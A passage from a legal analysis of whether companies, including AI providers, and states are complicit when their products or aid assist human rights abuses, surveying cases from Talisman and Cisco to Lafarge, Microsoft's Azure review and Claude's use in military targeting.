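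The claim against IBM in the same litigation is the closest early parallel to a custom AI contract. The plaintiffs alleged that IBM had sold the government computers and developed software "specifically designed to produce identity documents and effectuate denationalization", which meant stripping black South Africans of their citizenship. In 2009 a trial judge accepted that this could be substantial assistance. But in 2015 the Second Circuit ended the case, partly because its test required purpose, and the allegation that IBM had built software for denationalization did not plausibly show that IBM's own purpose was to take away anybody's citizenship.

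### Bombers at Heglig

Talisman Energy, a Canadian company, bought a quarter of an oil consortium in southern Sudan in October 1998, during a civil war. State-owned companies from China, Malaysia and Sudan held the rest. According to the Second Circuit, the consortium and the government built all-weather roads linking the oil concessions to military bases, and the consortium improved two airstrips, at Heglig and Unity, which the air force used for attacks. Consortium workers refuelled the air force's planes, sometimes with the consortium's own fuel. The government received more than half of the profits.

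Talisman's managers knew a great deal about this. Before the purchase, a security chief for the previous owner advised them not to invest, because Talisman's help would tip the military balance. One of Talisman's security advisers saw crews loading 500-pound bombs onto planes at Heglig. A 1999 report described a plan to clear all settlements and commerce from a buffer zone around the oil camps. In February 2001 the chief executive, Jim Buckee, wrote to the defence minister urging restraint. He dropped his objection to helicopter gunships after a missile attack on Heglig that August.

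The court held that the plaintiffs had to show purpose and had no evidence of it. Roads and airstrips have obvious innocent uses in a remote oilfield, and the workers needed protection because rebels were firing mortars at their camps and laying mines in their work areas. Nothing indicated that anyone had paid royalties in order to fund atrocities. Buckee's letter and the security reports even helped the company. Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs wrote that, because the test was purpose, "all this evidence of knowledge (and protest) cuts against Talisman's liability."

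Jacobs worried that a knowledge test would let private plaintiffs impose embargoes, because they could sue any company that did business in Sudan while knowing about its government's crimes. This is a fair objection to a rule based on knowledge alone, but also requiring substantial help would probably protect a company that only paid its taxes. It would be less likely to protect one that refuelled bombers, though Talisman had a separate defence, because there was no evidence that it took part in the refuelling.

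### Two rulings in 2011

Clifford Chance's *2011 Year-In-Review* (2012), the law firm's survey of these cases, lists the mental state required for accessory liability among the controversies. Two appeals courts had reached opposite conclusions on that requirement within three months.

In *Doe v. Exxon Mobil*, villagers from the Indonesian province of Aceh sued the company, alleging that soldiers guarding a gas field for it had killed and tortured people. They alleged that ExxonMobil had paid and trained the soldiers and let them use its buildings while knowing about the army's record of abuse. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that complicity required knowledge but not purpose. It later vacated that ruling after the Supreme Court restricted claims about events overseas. The villagers continued their case under ordinary tort law, and ExxonMobil settled in 2023, shortly before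 trial.

*Aziz v. Alcolac* concerned thiodiglycol, a chemical with industrial uses such as textile dyeing. Saddam Hussein's government used it to make mustard gas for attacks on the Kurds. Midpage's case summary, *Aziz v. Alcolac, Inc* (2011), reports that the American manufacturer, Alcolac, knew the chemical could be used in weapons and had received warnings about export restrictions. Alcolac shipped large orders to intermediaries, including a Brooklyn firm linked to deliveries to Iraq. The Fourth Circuit held that liability required purpose. It dismissed the claim because the Kurds had not pleaded enough facts to support it, according to Justia's *Aziz, et al. v. Alcolac, Inc., et al* (2011).

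The Fourth Circuit's judges were unanimous, as John Bellinger (2011) noted in *Another ATS Decision*. But Opinio Juris' *The Fourth Circuit Joins the International Law Improv* (2011) called the result "plainly wrong", because the court gave the Rome Statute the most weight while conceding that the statute is not customary law. The criticism is right about international law, but the best defence of the ruling is Katzmann's argument that American judges should enforce only the undisputed minimum.

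The timing of a dismissal also matters. The Kurds' suit against Alcolac was dismissed before they could collect evidence comparable to Talisman's internal reports, which the plaintiffs suing Talisman had seen before they lost. A purpose test is especially hard to meet before plaintiffs can see a company's files, which usually hold the best evidence of what it wanted.

### The Golden Shield

The suit against Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment, came closer than any other to Case D, in which a provider adapts a model for a security agency known for torture. The plaintiffs were thirteen Chinese nationals and one American who practised Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese Communist Party set out to suppress in 1999. They said officials had used a surveillance system called the Golden Shield to find them, then detained and tortured them to make them give up their beliefs.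 No court tested their allegations at trial, and Cisco has denied customising its products for repression.

The Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023) recounts the plaintiffs' allegation that China lacked the technology to build a surveillance system for tracking Falun Gong believers. Cisco allegedly competed for the work and was chosen in 2001 to submit a design. According to the plaintiffs, its engineers in California compiled a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity that identified Falun Gong users, and added new ones with regular software upgrades. The engineers also allegedly connected databases of believers' relatives, contacts and interrogation records so that police across the country could consult them. The plaintiffs further allege that Cisco trained officers of Office 610, the Party body in charge of the persecution.

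The complaint contained plenty of evidence that Cisco knew about the abuse. In its brochures, Cisco offered help with the *douzheng* of Falun Gong, a term for the Chinese Communist Party's violent campaigns against its enemies. A Cisco software engineer allegedly called *douzheng* a "major purpose" of the software, and believers were called "viruses" in a training session. Shareholders raised human rights concerns in seven resolutions between 2002 and 2010. Newspapers and the US State Department reported the torture throughout this period.

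The Ninth Circuit held that the claim against the company could proceed because customary international law requires only knowing assistance. It relied mainly on cases from the Zyklon B trial through the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone. It treated the Rome Statute as a political compromise, and noted that the treaty does not define "purpose" and provides that it should not be used to limit customary law. The Second Circuit had cited the acquittal of the banker Karl Rasche to show that the post-war judges required purpose. The Ninth Circuit answered that Rasche was acquitted because a loan was not the kind of help that created liability, regardless of his purpose. It also accepted the Sierra Leone tribunal's looser standard, which requires only awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that the help would assist a crime.

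Cisco argued that police could use its tools lawfully. The court agreed that police sometimes did, but said the tools' effect on the crimes was what mattered. It quoted the tribunal that convicted Charles Taylor, which had observed that "perfectly innocuous items, such as satellite phones" can assist atrocities. The court's answer is convincing on the conduct element, though lawful uses still bear on what a seller knows.

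In a footnote, the judges added that the allegations would probably satisfy a purpose test too. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had described the persecution of Falun Gong as a lucrative opportunity, and that it would not have won the contracts without tailoring its help to that persecution. The Second Circuit, however, had refused to infer purpose from IBM's tailored software. Courts that require purpose can therefore differ in their conclusions roughly as much as courts that apply different tests.

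### What the Supreme Court left unanswered

In January 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026) but took up only two of Cisco's three questions. These asked whether victims could sue accessories at all under the Alien Tort Statute and the Torture Victim Protection Act, a 1991 law that allows suits against individuals but not companies. The Court did not take up the other question, which was whether "mere knowledge rather than purpose suffices" for accessory liability.

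The Court reversed the Ninth Circuit on June 23, in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that the Alien Tort Statute gives courts power to hear cases but creates no right to sue, and that judges may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law. *Sosa* had left room for judges to do so in rare cases, but Barrett wrote that only Congress should weigh the drawbacks of such suits, which almost always involve judging a foreign government's conduct. She left in place three claims listed by the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. Because the victims had no right to sue for torture under the statute, they could not use it to sue for aiding torture either.

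She also held that the 1991 law does not cover accessories. It applies to anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. That includes someone who orders the torture but, in her reading, not someone a step or more removed who only helps. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* reports votes of 6–3 on the first statute and 8–1 on the second.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent is strongest on the statute's history. She asked why judges may hear claims for piracy, which appear nowhere in the text, but not claims for torture, which the world condemns just as firmly. She cited opinions from the 1790s in which Thomas Jefferson and two attorneys general thought that the law covered kidnapping enslaved people from foreign colonies and plundering a settlement in Sierra Leone. Neither offense fits Blackstone's list. Barrett answered that judges of that period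 believed they were discovering such claims in existing law, while modern judges know they would be inventing them. But Sotomayor pointed out that the Court already knew this in 2004 and still left open the possibility of new claims.

Sotomayor's reply on foreign policy is also persuasive in this case. American presidents and Congress had repeatedly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the suit, although it had objected to an earlier one against its own officials. Judges could dismiss suits that endangered diplomacy. Judge Morgan Christen, a member of the Ninth Circuit panel, wanted to dismiss the claims against Cisco for that reason, but she would not have barred every other suit. The suits had not overwhelmed the courts either. A study that Sotomayor cites found only about 300 in the statute's whole history, of which 52 succeeded.

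She was alone in her reading of the 1991 law. She thought that a company that equips a torture chamber, or an informant who tells interrogators about a victim's weaknesses, "subjects" the victim to torture. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, who had joined the rest of her dissent, did not read the word that broadly.

None of the opinions chose between knowledge and purpose. The Ninth Circuit's ruling lost its force for a reason unrelated to mental states, so lawyers elsewhere can still cite its survey of the tribunals for whatever persuasive value it has. The immediate effect on American technology companies is large. Batt (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* that they had been unusually exposed to liability, because the statute reached only conduct with a strong American connection and their engineers can help with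 persecution abroad while working in California.

Victims of the agency in Case D would now have to sue in another country or rely on state tort law or foreign law in an American court. Those routes are harder but still available. ExxonMobil settled after the villagers' international law claims failed, and Batt notes that in 2024 a Florida jury held the banana company Chiquita responsible under Colombian law for financing a paramilitary group that had killed the plaintiffs' relatives. The court would then have to decide what mental state the applicable law requires.

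### The same chemical in a Dutch court

In the 1980s Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol, the same chemical as in Alcolac's case. Dutch prosecutors charged him as an accessory to Iraq's gas attacks. He said he had thought the chemical was for the textile industry, but the judges did not believe him. Under Dutch law a helper's intent includes knowingly accepting a considerable chance that the crime will happen, so the judges did not have to find that he wished the Kurds harm. In 2005 a court in The Hague sentenced him to 15 years for complicity in war crimes. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years, and the Dutch Supreme Court cut it by six months in 2009 because the case had taken too long.

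The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved he knew that Saddam Hussein's government meant to destroy the Kurds as a group.

Alcolac and van Anraat involved the same chemical and different mental standards, but the cases differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the standard. Dutch prosecutors had years to investigate, and van Anraat dealt with Iraq much more directly than Alcolac, which sold through intermediaries. Even so, he would have been difficult to convict under the Fourth Circuit's test, because all the evidence suggested that his motive was money.

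### Lafarge

The French cement maker Lafarge kept a plant running in northern Syria after other French companies had left in 2012. It evacuated its foreign staff, while its Syrian employees continued working among checkpoints, snipers and kidnappers. It used intermediaries to pay three armed groups, including Islamic State, so that lorries, workers and raw materials could get through.

In September 2021 France's highest criminal court, the Cour de cassation, ruled that this could make the company an accomplice to crimes against humanity. An appeal court had thrown out that charge because Lafarge wanted to keep its factory open and did not share Islamic State's aims. The Cour de cassation held that an accomplice need not belong to the criminal organisation or support its plan, as long as he knows that the principals are committing or will commit such crimes and his help makes them easier.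 Paying millions to a group whose purpose is entirely criminal can be enough, even if the payer's aim is commercial. The judges reasoned that many acts of complicity would otherwise go unpunished, even though the accumulation of such acts makes crimes on this scale possible.

The first verdict concerned a different offence. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge of financing terrorism in 2013 and 2014 and of violating sanctions. According to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), the court found that the company had paid the groups nearly €5.6 million. It fined Lafarge €1.125 million for the terrorism offence, the maximum allowed and about a fifth of what the company had paid them. It also imposed a €4.57 million fine for the sanctions violations, to be shared between Lafarge and four former executives. The former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, received six years in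 prison and his deputy, Christian Herrault, five. Both went to jail at once, and their lawyers said they would appeal.

Lafarge's lawyers said that the armed groups had extorted the money. The court answered that the company could have closed the plant, and that it had received a lot in return, including passes for its lorries and help against Turkish competitors. In *An unprecedented verdict*, Kiefer and Lavite (2026), whose organisations helped to bring the case, report that the judges accepted that the defendants sought profit and did not share the groups' ideology, but found that their awareness of what the groups did was enough to prove intent.

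The separate investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity was still open when the court gave this verdict. That case will be harder to prove because prosecutors must connect the payments to particular atrocities, such as the killing of Yazidis, whereas the terrorism offence required only that Lafarge provided the money knowing its intended use.

### Surveillance software and Sudanese oil

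The French company Amesys sold an internet monitoring system called Eagle to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya under a contract signed in 2007. After the regime fell, former prisoners said that interrogators had confronted them with their own emails. In 2021 French investigating judges placed the company and several people who had worked for it under formal investigation for complicity in torture. This step requires serious or consistent evidence but is not a finding of guilt. The following year a Paris appeal court upheld the formal investigation of Amesys and its executives but cancelled that of two employees. The same court later cancelled similar charges over a newer system that a related company, Nexa, had sold to Egypt.

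These investigations are more useful to AI companies than Lafarge's conviction. Complicity is much harder to establish when a company sells a surveillance system to a police force than when it pays Islamic State, because the system has lawful uses and the police do lawful work. Under the French rule of 2021, Amesys cannot defend itself by saying it only wanted the contract, but prosecutors still have to show that its executives knew the police would use Eagle to find people and torture them.

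Swedish prosecutors charged Ian Lundin, the former chairman of Lundin Oil, and Alex Schneiter, a former chief executive, with complicity in war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003, during the war in which Talisman was involved. Lundin Oil held the concession known as Block 5A, where some of Talisman's accusers lived. Prosecutors alleged that the company asked the Sudanese government to secure its drilling area, understanding that the army and its militias would attack civilians to do so, or at least indifferent to whether they did. Both men deny the charges. Their trial opened in Stockholm in September 2023 and was scheduled to run into 2026.

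Swedish law can treat indifference to a known risk as intent, so the prosecutors can use much the same evidence that failed against Talisman. The facts are also somewhat worse for the defendants, because Lundin's managers allegedly asked for military action that had not yet happened, whereas Talisman bought into a project that the army already guarded.

### Working for profit

A business that makes money from a crime did not necessarily want it, though victims' lawyers often argue that it must have. Talisman benefited from the attacks in Sudan, which cleared land around its wells, but it could have pumped the same oil in peacetime with much less trouble. Its accusers therefore needed evidence beyond the benefit that it had wanted the attacks. The Ninth Circuit came close to overlooking this distinction in an earlier case about Nestlé, where it held that the company's alleged support for child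 slavery on cocoa farms, in order to reduce costs, satisfied the purpose test. That conclusion makes sense if Nestlé chose those farms because forced labour made them cheaper, but not if it merely happened to pay less. The allegations against Cisco are stronger than those against Talisman in this respect, because without a campaign to find Falun Gong believers there would have been no contract to find them.

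If knowledge is enough, guilt does not depend on motive. Motive may still affect the sentence, and the Dutch judges held van Anraat's greed against him. Suppose the policy team at the provider in Case D emails its chief executive to object that the agency is using the model to choose whom to interrogate under torture, and he keeps the contract because it pays well. Under the test in *Talisman*, his lawyers would want the jury to see that email, since it suggests that nobody at the company wanted the torture. In Paris, the same email would be the prosecution's best evidence, because it shows that he was told about the torture.

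## When one state aids another's wrongdoing

The security agency in Case D belongs to a government, and a second government may have helped it get the model, perhaps by paying for it or licensing the export. International law has a rule for states that help other states do wrong. Its text requires only knowledge, but the official commentary seems to require purpose as well, and lawyers still disagree about which to follow.

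### Article 16, clause by clause

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of independent lawyers, set out the rule in article 16 of its Articles on State Responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, held that article 16 reflects customary law, which binds every state.

Under article 16, a state that "aids or assists" another state's wrongful act is responsible if it gives the help "with knowledge of the circumstances" and would itself have broken international law by doing the same thing. Unlike an accomplice in criminal law, the helper answers only for its own assistance, so it may owe the victims much less than the state it helped.

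Aid can be weapons, money, intelligence or the use of an airbase. It doesn't include encouragement or, on the traditional view, omissions (Moynihan, *Aiding and Assisting*, Chatham House, 2016). The aid need not be essential, but it must contribute significantly to the wrong. Letting another state refuel its bombers on the way to an illegal attack is probably enough, but giving ten jeeps to its traffic police probably isn't, even if the gift frees other jeeps for use in abuses elsewhere. By the same reasoning, supplying a model that answers a ministry's routine letters probably isn't enough either. American terrorism law is harsher here, since the Supreme Court has allowed even peaceful help to be punished, partly because such help frees other resources.

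*Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law* (Milanovic, 2021) points out that the clause on knowledge covers two separate facts. Suppose one state sends another intelligence about a prisoner, and interrogators use it while torturing him. The sender might have known about the torture but not that anyone would use its intelligence there, or it might have been sure that any interrogator would use the intelligence but unsure whether there would be torture. The agency's record in Case D is evidence of future torture, but much weaker evidence that the agency will use the model for it.

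Lawyers also disagree about whether the helper must know that the act is illegal. Moynihan reports that most commentators require knowledge of "specific illegality". Milanovic thinks it is enough to know the facts that make the act illegal, so a state that helps with an unlawful invasion can't escape responsibility by saying that it thought the invasion was lawful. These views are closer than they sound, because Moynihan's own example is a state that supplies weapons without knowing that the buyer will use them in indiscriminate attacks, which is ignorance of a fact rather than of the law.

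The last clause protects a state that has no equivalent obligation. China would not breach article 16 by helping Britain violate a right that exists only under the European Convention on Human Rights, which China has never joined. The clause does not protect the helper in a case like D because the ban on torture binds all states.

### The text and the commentary

The Commission's commentary, published with the articles, adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the wrongful act and give its aid "with a view to" doing so. A government that sells shells to an ally only for the money, knowing that the ally will fire them at a hospital, is responsible under the text of the articles but arguably not under the commentary.

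During the drafting, one member of the International Law Commission said that intent was very difficult to establish and should only increase a helping state's responsibility, not be a condition of it. The United States wanted an explicit intent requirement. The Netherlands wanted to cover a state that "should have known" the circumstances, but the Commission did not accept that proposal.

Miles Jackson, Vladyslav Lanovoy and Vaughan Lowe favour a knowledge test. Milanovic summarises their side's arguments. One is that the text deserves more weight than the commentary because the Commission examined it more closely. Another is that an official who knowingly helps with a war crime can be convicted under customary criminal law, so it would be strange if the official's state were not responsible at all, given that standards for states are generally lower than those for criminals.

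James Crawford, who led the last years of the drafting, and Helmut Aust read the text together with the commentary and conclude that complicity requires intent. Supporters of this view doubt that governments would have accepted a weaker test, and worry that a knowledge test would discourage useful cooperation, for example against terrorism. They also point out that states regularly help partners with bad records. This last point is a weak objection to the knowledge test, because a government can know that its partner has a bad record without knowing that its help will contribute to the next abuse.

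Moynihan accepts that article 16 requires intent, but argues that near-certain knowledge is a form of intent. She borrows this idea from article 30 of the Rome Statute. On this view, a state that is virtually certain its aid will serve an unlawful act can't defend itself by saying it had some other purpose.

James Stewart makes much the same argument about aiding under the Rome Statute, but it is stronger here. Article 16 uses only the word "knowledge", whereas the Rome Statute contrasts "purpose" with "knowledge", and the Commission mentioned intent in its commentary but never defined it. Moynihan's reading gives effect to both the article and the commentary, while a strict purpose test would make the word "knowledge" almost redundant.

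The rival scholars also disagree less than their labels suggest. Crawford was willing to impute intent to a state with actual or near-certain knowledge. Jackson thinks the dispute therefore has little practical effect. Aust, writing with Georg Nolte, accepted that enough knowledge can sometimes make up for a lack of intent.

Milanovic calls the choice between knowledge and intent a false dilemma. He would hold a state responsible if it wanted to facilitate the wrong, was practically certain that it would do so, or would have been certain but for its wilful blindness. A state that wants to facilitate the wrong is responsible even if it doubts that its aid will be useful. For example, if an official sends intelligence to help torturers, thinking it will probably be useless, his state is responsible if they use it. Milanovic excludes recklessness because article 16 applies to every rule of international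 law, including those on trade and investment, and governments could hardly cooperate if they were responsible for every risk they noticed.

Constructive knowledge is not enough on Moynihan's reading either, and article 16 creates no duty to enquire. But a government that ignores credible evidence, such as court judgments or the reports of fact-finding commissions, may be wilfully blind. A state also can't rely on its minister's ignorance if a junior intelligence officer knew, since it has the knowledge of anyone whose acts count as its own.

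This account calls for some caution because it rests on very few judgments. Nolte and Aust warned that the rules on complicity were too undeveloped to give clear answers in every case.

### Srebrenica

The most important of those judgments is *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). Bosnian Serb forces had murdered more than 7,000 men and boys after taking Srebrenica in July 1995, and the ICJ held that the killings were genocide. Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, had given those forces money and military support for years. Bosnia argued that this support made Serbia an accomplice.

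The Genocide Convention bans complicity but doesn't define the mental state it requires, so the Court used article 16 as an analogy. It held that complicity in genocide requires "at the least" that the helper acted knowingly and was aware of the killers' genocidal intent. The evidence did not show even that, so the judges didn't have to decide whether complicity requires anything more. Crawford took "at the least" as a hint that it does, but the phrase could equally mean that the Court was leaving the question open.

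The Court accepted that some of the Yugoslav aid had helped the killers. But the Bosnian Serb leaders decided on the massacre only shortly before carrying it out, and the Court found no conclusive proof that the Yugoslav government was "clearly aware" of the decision while it continued to supply them. The judges rejected the charge of complicity by eleven votes to four.

The Court nevertheless found, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. That duty arises as soon as a state knows, or should normally have known, of a serious risk, and Serbia did not use its influence over the Bosnian Serbs. It was therefore responsible for failing to act, even though the same information had not made it an accomplice. The Court could set a demanding test for complicity and still hold Serbia responsible because the duty to prevent genocide was separate. Milanovic points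 out that victims of most other wrongs have no such duty to rely on.

### Arms for Israel

In March 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany at the ICJ over the war in Gaza. It alleged that Germany was facilitating genocide and breaches of the laws of war by sending arms to Israel and by suspending funding for UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Nicaragua asked the Court to order Germany to stop its military aid during the case.

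On 30 April 2024 the International Court of Justice voted fifteen to one to refuse Nicaragua's request for emergency measures against Germany over its arms exports to Israel. Germany had told the Court that the value of its export licences for Israel fell from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. It also said it had licensed weapons of war four times since the Hamas attack of 7 October, and that two of those licences were for training ammunition. The Court declined to dismiss the case, and reminded all states of their duty to avoid the risk that arms they transfer will be used to violate the Genocide and Geneva Conventions.

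In the order, the judges decided only that the circumstances did not call for emergency measures. They made no finding about what Germany knew, so the order was not a victory for Germany on complicity, though people sometimes cite it as one. Nicaragua also faces an obstacle unrelated to what Germany knew or intended. The ICJ will not rule on one state's responsibility if it must first decide whether an absent state broke the law, and Israel is not a party to the case.

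Article 6(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is more specific. It bars a state from authorising a transfer of arms if the state has "knowledge at the time of authorization" that the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. The article doesn't mention purpose or intent, so a government that knew this has no defence even if it approved the sale only for the sake of jobs at home. A state breaks article 6(3) when it signs the licence, whereas article 16 applies only if the wrongful act happens.

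The meaning of "knowledge" is contested here too. When Switzerland joined the treaty, it declared that a state must refuse if it has reliable information giving substantial grounds to believe that the buyer would use the arms for these crimes, a standard well short of near certainty. Article 7 sets a still lower threshold. Even a government that lacks knowledge must assess the risks of an export and refuse if there is an "overriding" risk of serious violations.

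The Arms Trade Treaty covers tanks, combat aircraft, missiles, small arms and similar weapons, and their ammunition and parts. It doesn't cover language models, although it does cover a missile that contains one. The United States, where the leading AI companies are based, signed the treaty but never ratified it.

### How rules for states reach AI companies

Article 16 doesn't bind companies, and no victim can sue an AI provider under it. It can still matter to providers in three ways.

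If a government gives an allied police force a model for tracking dissidents, article 16 applies just as it would to a gift of weapons. Licensing a private company's export can also be aid, which is why Nicaragua's case concerned German licences as well as German gifts. But many governments don't require a licence to export a model, and in those countries the state does nothing when a company sells one abroad. The American government adopted a rule in January 2025 that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, then announced in May that it would not enforce it. A government that controls exports carefully has more chances to become an accessory than one that doesn't review them.

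Under the Commission's articles, a company's conduct can also count as the state's own if the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, if the state directs or controls the particular conduct, or if the state later adopts that conduct as its own. An AI company that handled a country's asylum decisions under a statute might meet the first condition, but one with only an ordinary supply contract would not. The ICJ held that even heavy American funding and support for the Nicaraguan contras did not make everything they did an act of the United States. When a company's conduct is attributed to the state, the state becomes responsible for it, and what the company's staff knew may count as the state's knowledge. The company itself gains no obligation under article 16.

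Finally, lawyers can reason by analogy. The ICJ did so in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, since the Bosnian Serb forces were not a state either. For companies, the most relevant document is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Principles are not legally binding, but many large technology companies say they follow them.

The Guiding Principles set a higher standard for companies than any complicity rule does. A company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses. It should also try to prevent abuses that are directly linked to its products through a business relationship, even if it has not contributed to them. To find such abuses, it should investigate its operations and business relationships, which is called due diligence. It should do so even if it has seen no credible warning, in which case Article 16 would not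 require a state to investigate.

Under the principles, a company that finds abuse by a customer should use whatever influence it has, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. The commentary on the principles treats legal complicity separately. It says that most international criminal cases support a test of whether the accused knowingly gave assistance that had a substantial effect on the crime. So a company can fall short of the principles without being legally complicit.

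### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Nine days later Microsoft announced a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

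Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had checked its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's content. It found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He thanked *The Guardian* because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

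Microsoft had received earlier warnings. The New Arab mentions a February 2025 Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology. In May, the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza. On the most cautious reading, Microsoft knew of public allegations from February and a much more specific one from August, and had its own supporting evidence by late September.

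If the supplier had been a state, the February reports would probably not have amounted to near-certain knowledge under article 16, but they would have made it harder to plead ignorance later if the state had done nothing. A state that kept providing the storage after seeing the review's evidence would have had serious difficulty avoiding responsibility, provided that the surveillance was unlawful and the storage contributed significantly to it. Smith said that Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, but he did not say that the surveillance was unlawful, and a breach of contract is not necessarily a breach of international law.

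The withdrawal was not an admission of guilt either. Moynihan argues that when a state ends its aid because the facts, or its knowledge of them, have changed, this should not necessarily imply that it was responsible before. The same seems right for companies, because lawyers would advise suppliers against stopping if it counted as proof of guilt.

The Guiding Principles are stricter. A company that sells storage and AI to an army at war has reason to check how the army uses them before a newspaper investigates. In a letter published in October, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that was contributing to grave abuses by Israeli authorities, not just the services it had disabled.

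The withdrawal may not have ended the surveillance. According to a *Guardian* report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. That limits what Microsoft achieved, but complicity depends on whether Microsoft was still helping.

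### Claude and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that the strike killed an estimated 120 children. In the first 24 hours of the war, the Pentagon struck about 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, a targeting platform that runs Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude had played in the school strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen", but said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision.

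In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) identifies the alleged crime as "launching an indiscriminate attack" and adds that the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for a neighbouring military site had hit the school by accident. A criminal court would apply a much higher standard of proof than "reasonable grounds to believe".

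Claude's role in the Minab strike is still unknown. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Even if the report is right, it doesn't show that Claude produced the recommendation, because Maven includes more than Claude. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late October.

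Article 16 doesn't apply to Anthropic's part in this, since an American company was supplying its own government and no second state gave aid. If the same test were applied by analogy, Anthropic would be complicit only if it had been nearly certain both that American forces would commit a wrong of this kind and that Claude would contribute significantly to it. Nothing published so far shows that it was. Anyone who supplies a targeting system in wartime can expect some strikes to go wrong, but this is general knowledge, like that of the provider in Case A, though the consequences here are far worse.

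Amodei's point about the human decision shows that the military was the principal, but its supplier could still have been an accessory. An accessory always helps somebody else who makes the final decision. The SS officers who used Zyklon B, for example, also decided for themselves.

His ignorance of Claude's role is more relevant, but it would protect a supplier less over time. Moynihan lists fact-finding commissions among the credible sources that a state can't deliberately ignore. After the UN mission's report, a supplier would be closer to wilful blindness than it was in February if it kept providing a model for the same kind of targeting and chose not to ask what had gone wrong at Minab. Still, one unlawful strike wouldn't make the supplier nearly certain that another would follow. And if Anthropic were a state, an engineer's knowledge of what Claude had been doing could be enough, even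 if the chief executive didn't know.

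## When an AI company counts as knowing

Whether a company counts as knowing what one of its engineers knows depends on the country, the kind of case and how the information reached the company. Evidence of a customer's fraud might appear in an investigator's report, a victim's email, an automated flag, or text the model wrote while working out its answer. Courts have almost no experience with that last kind of evidence, though they have long dealt with investigators' reports.

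### One employee who knows

American criminal law attributes an employee's crimes to the company under respondeat superior. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, explain that the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors must also prove that at least one employee, who need not be senior, satisfied every element of the offence, including its mental state. In civil cases, courts generally treat a company as knowing what an employee knows if the information matters to that employee's duties. This would include a fraud investigator's findings, but not what a cleaner happened to see on the investigator's screen.

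English criminal law is stricter about whose knowledge counts as the company's. Prosecutors traditionally had to prove the guilt of someone who was the company's "directing mind and will". A 2023 statute added senior managers who commit economic crimes, such as fraud, while acting within their authority. The investigator in Case C is probably neither, so an English prosecutor would have to show that the report had reached someone more senior.

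Case C is complicated even in the United States, because the investigator knows about the fraud but doesn't help with it, while the software helps by continuing to answer. Nyquist and colleagues describe a similar problem in which Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest, while Employee B knows about a conflict but not about the certificate. The company has made a false statement, although neither employee has lied. A prosecutor in Case C should therefore look for a manager who read the investigator's report, could have closed the account, and decided to leave it open.

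### Adding up what employees know

Suppose no single employee at the company knows all the facts about a customer. A billing clerk notices that the customer has paid with a dozen different cards. A support agent reads a pensioner's complaint about a fake bank. An engineer sees the customer sending thousands of nearly identical requests. None of them thinks the fact they noticed is important, but the three facts together leave little doubt that the customer is committing fraud.

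The best-known authority for combining such facts is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer handed a teller several cheques, each for less than that amount, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jury that if Employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all." The appeal judges approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide work into small pieces and shouldn't be able to plead innocence because no single employee knew all the relevant facts.

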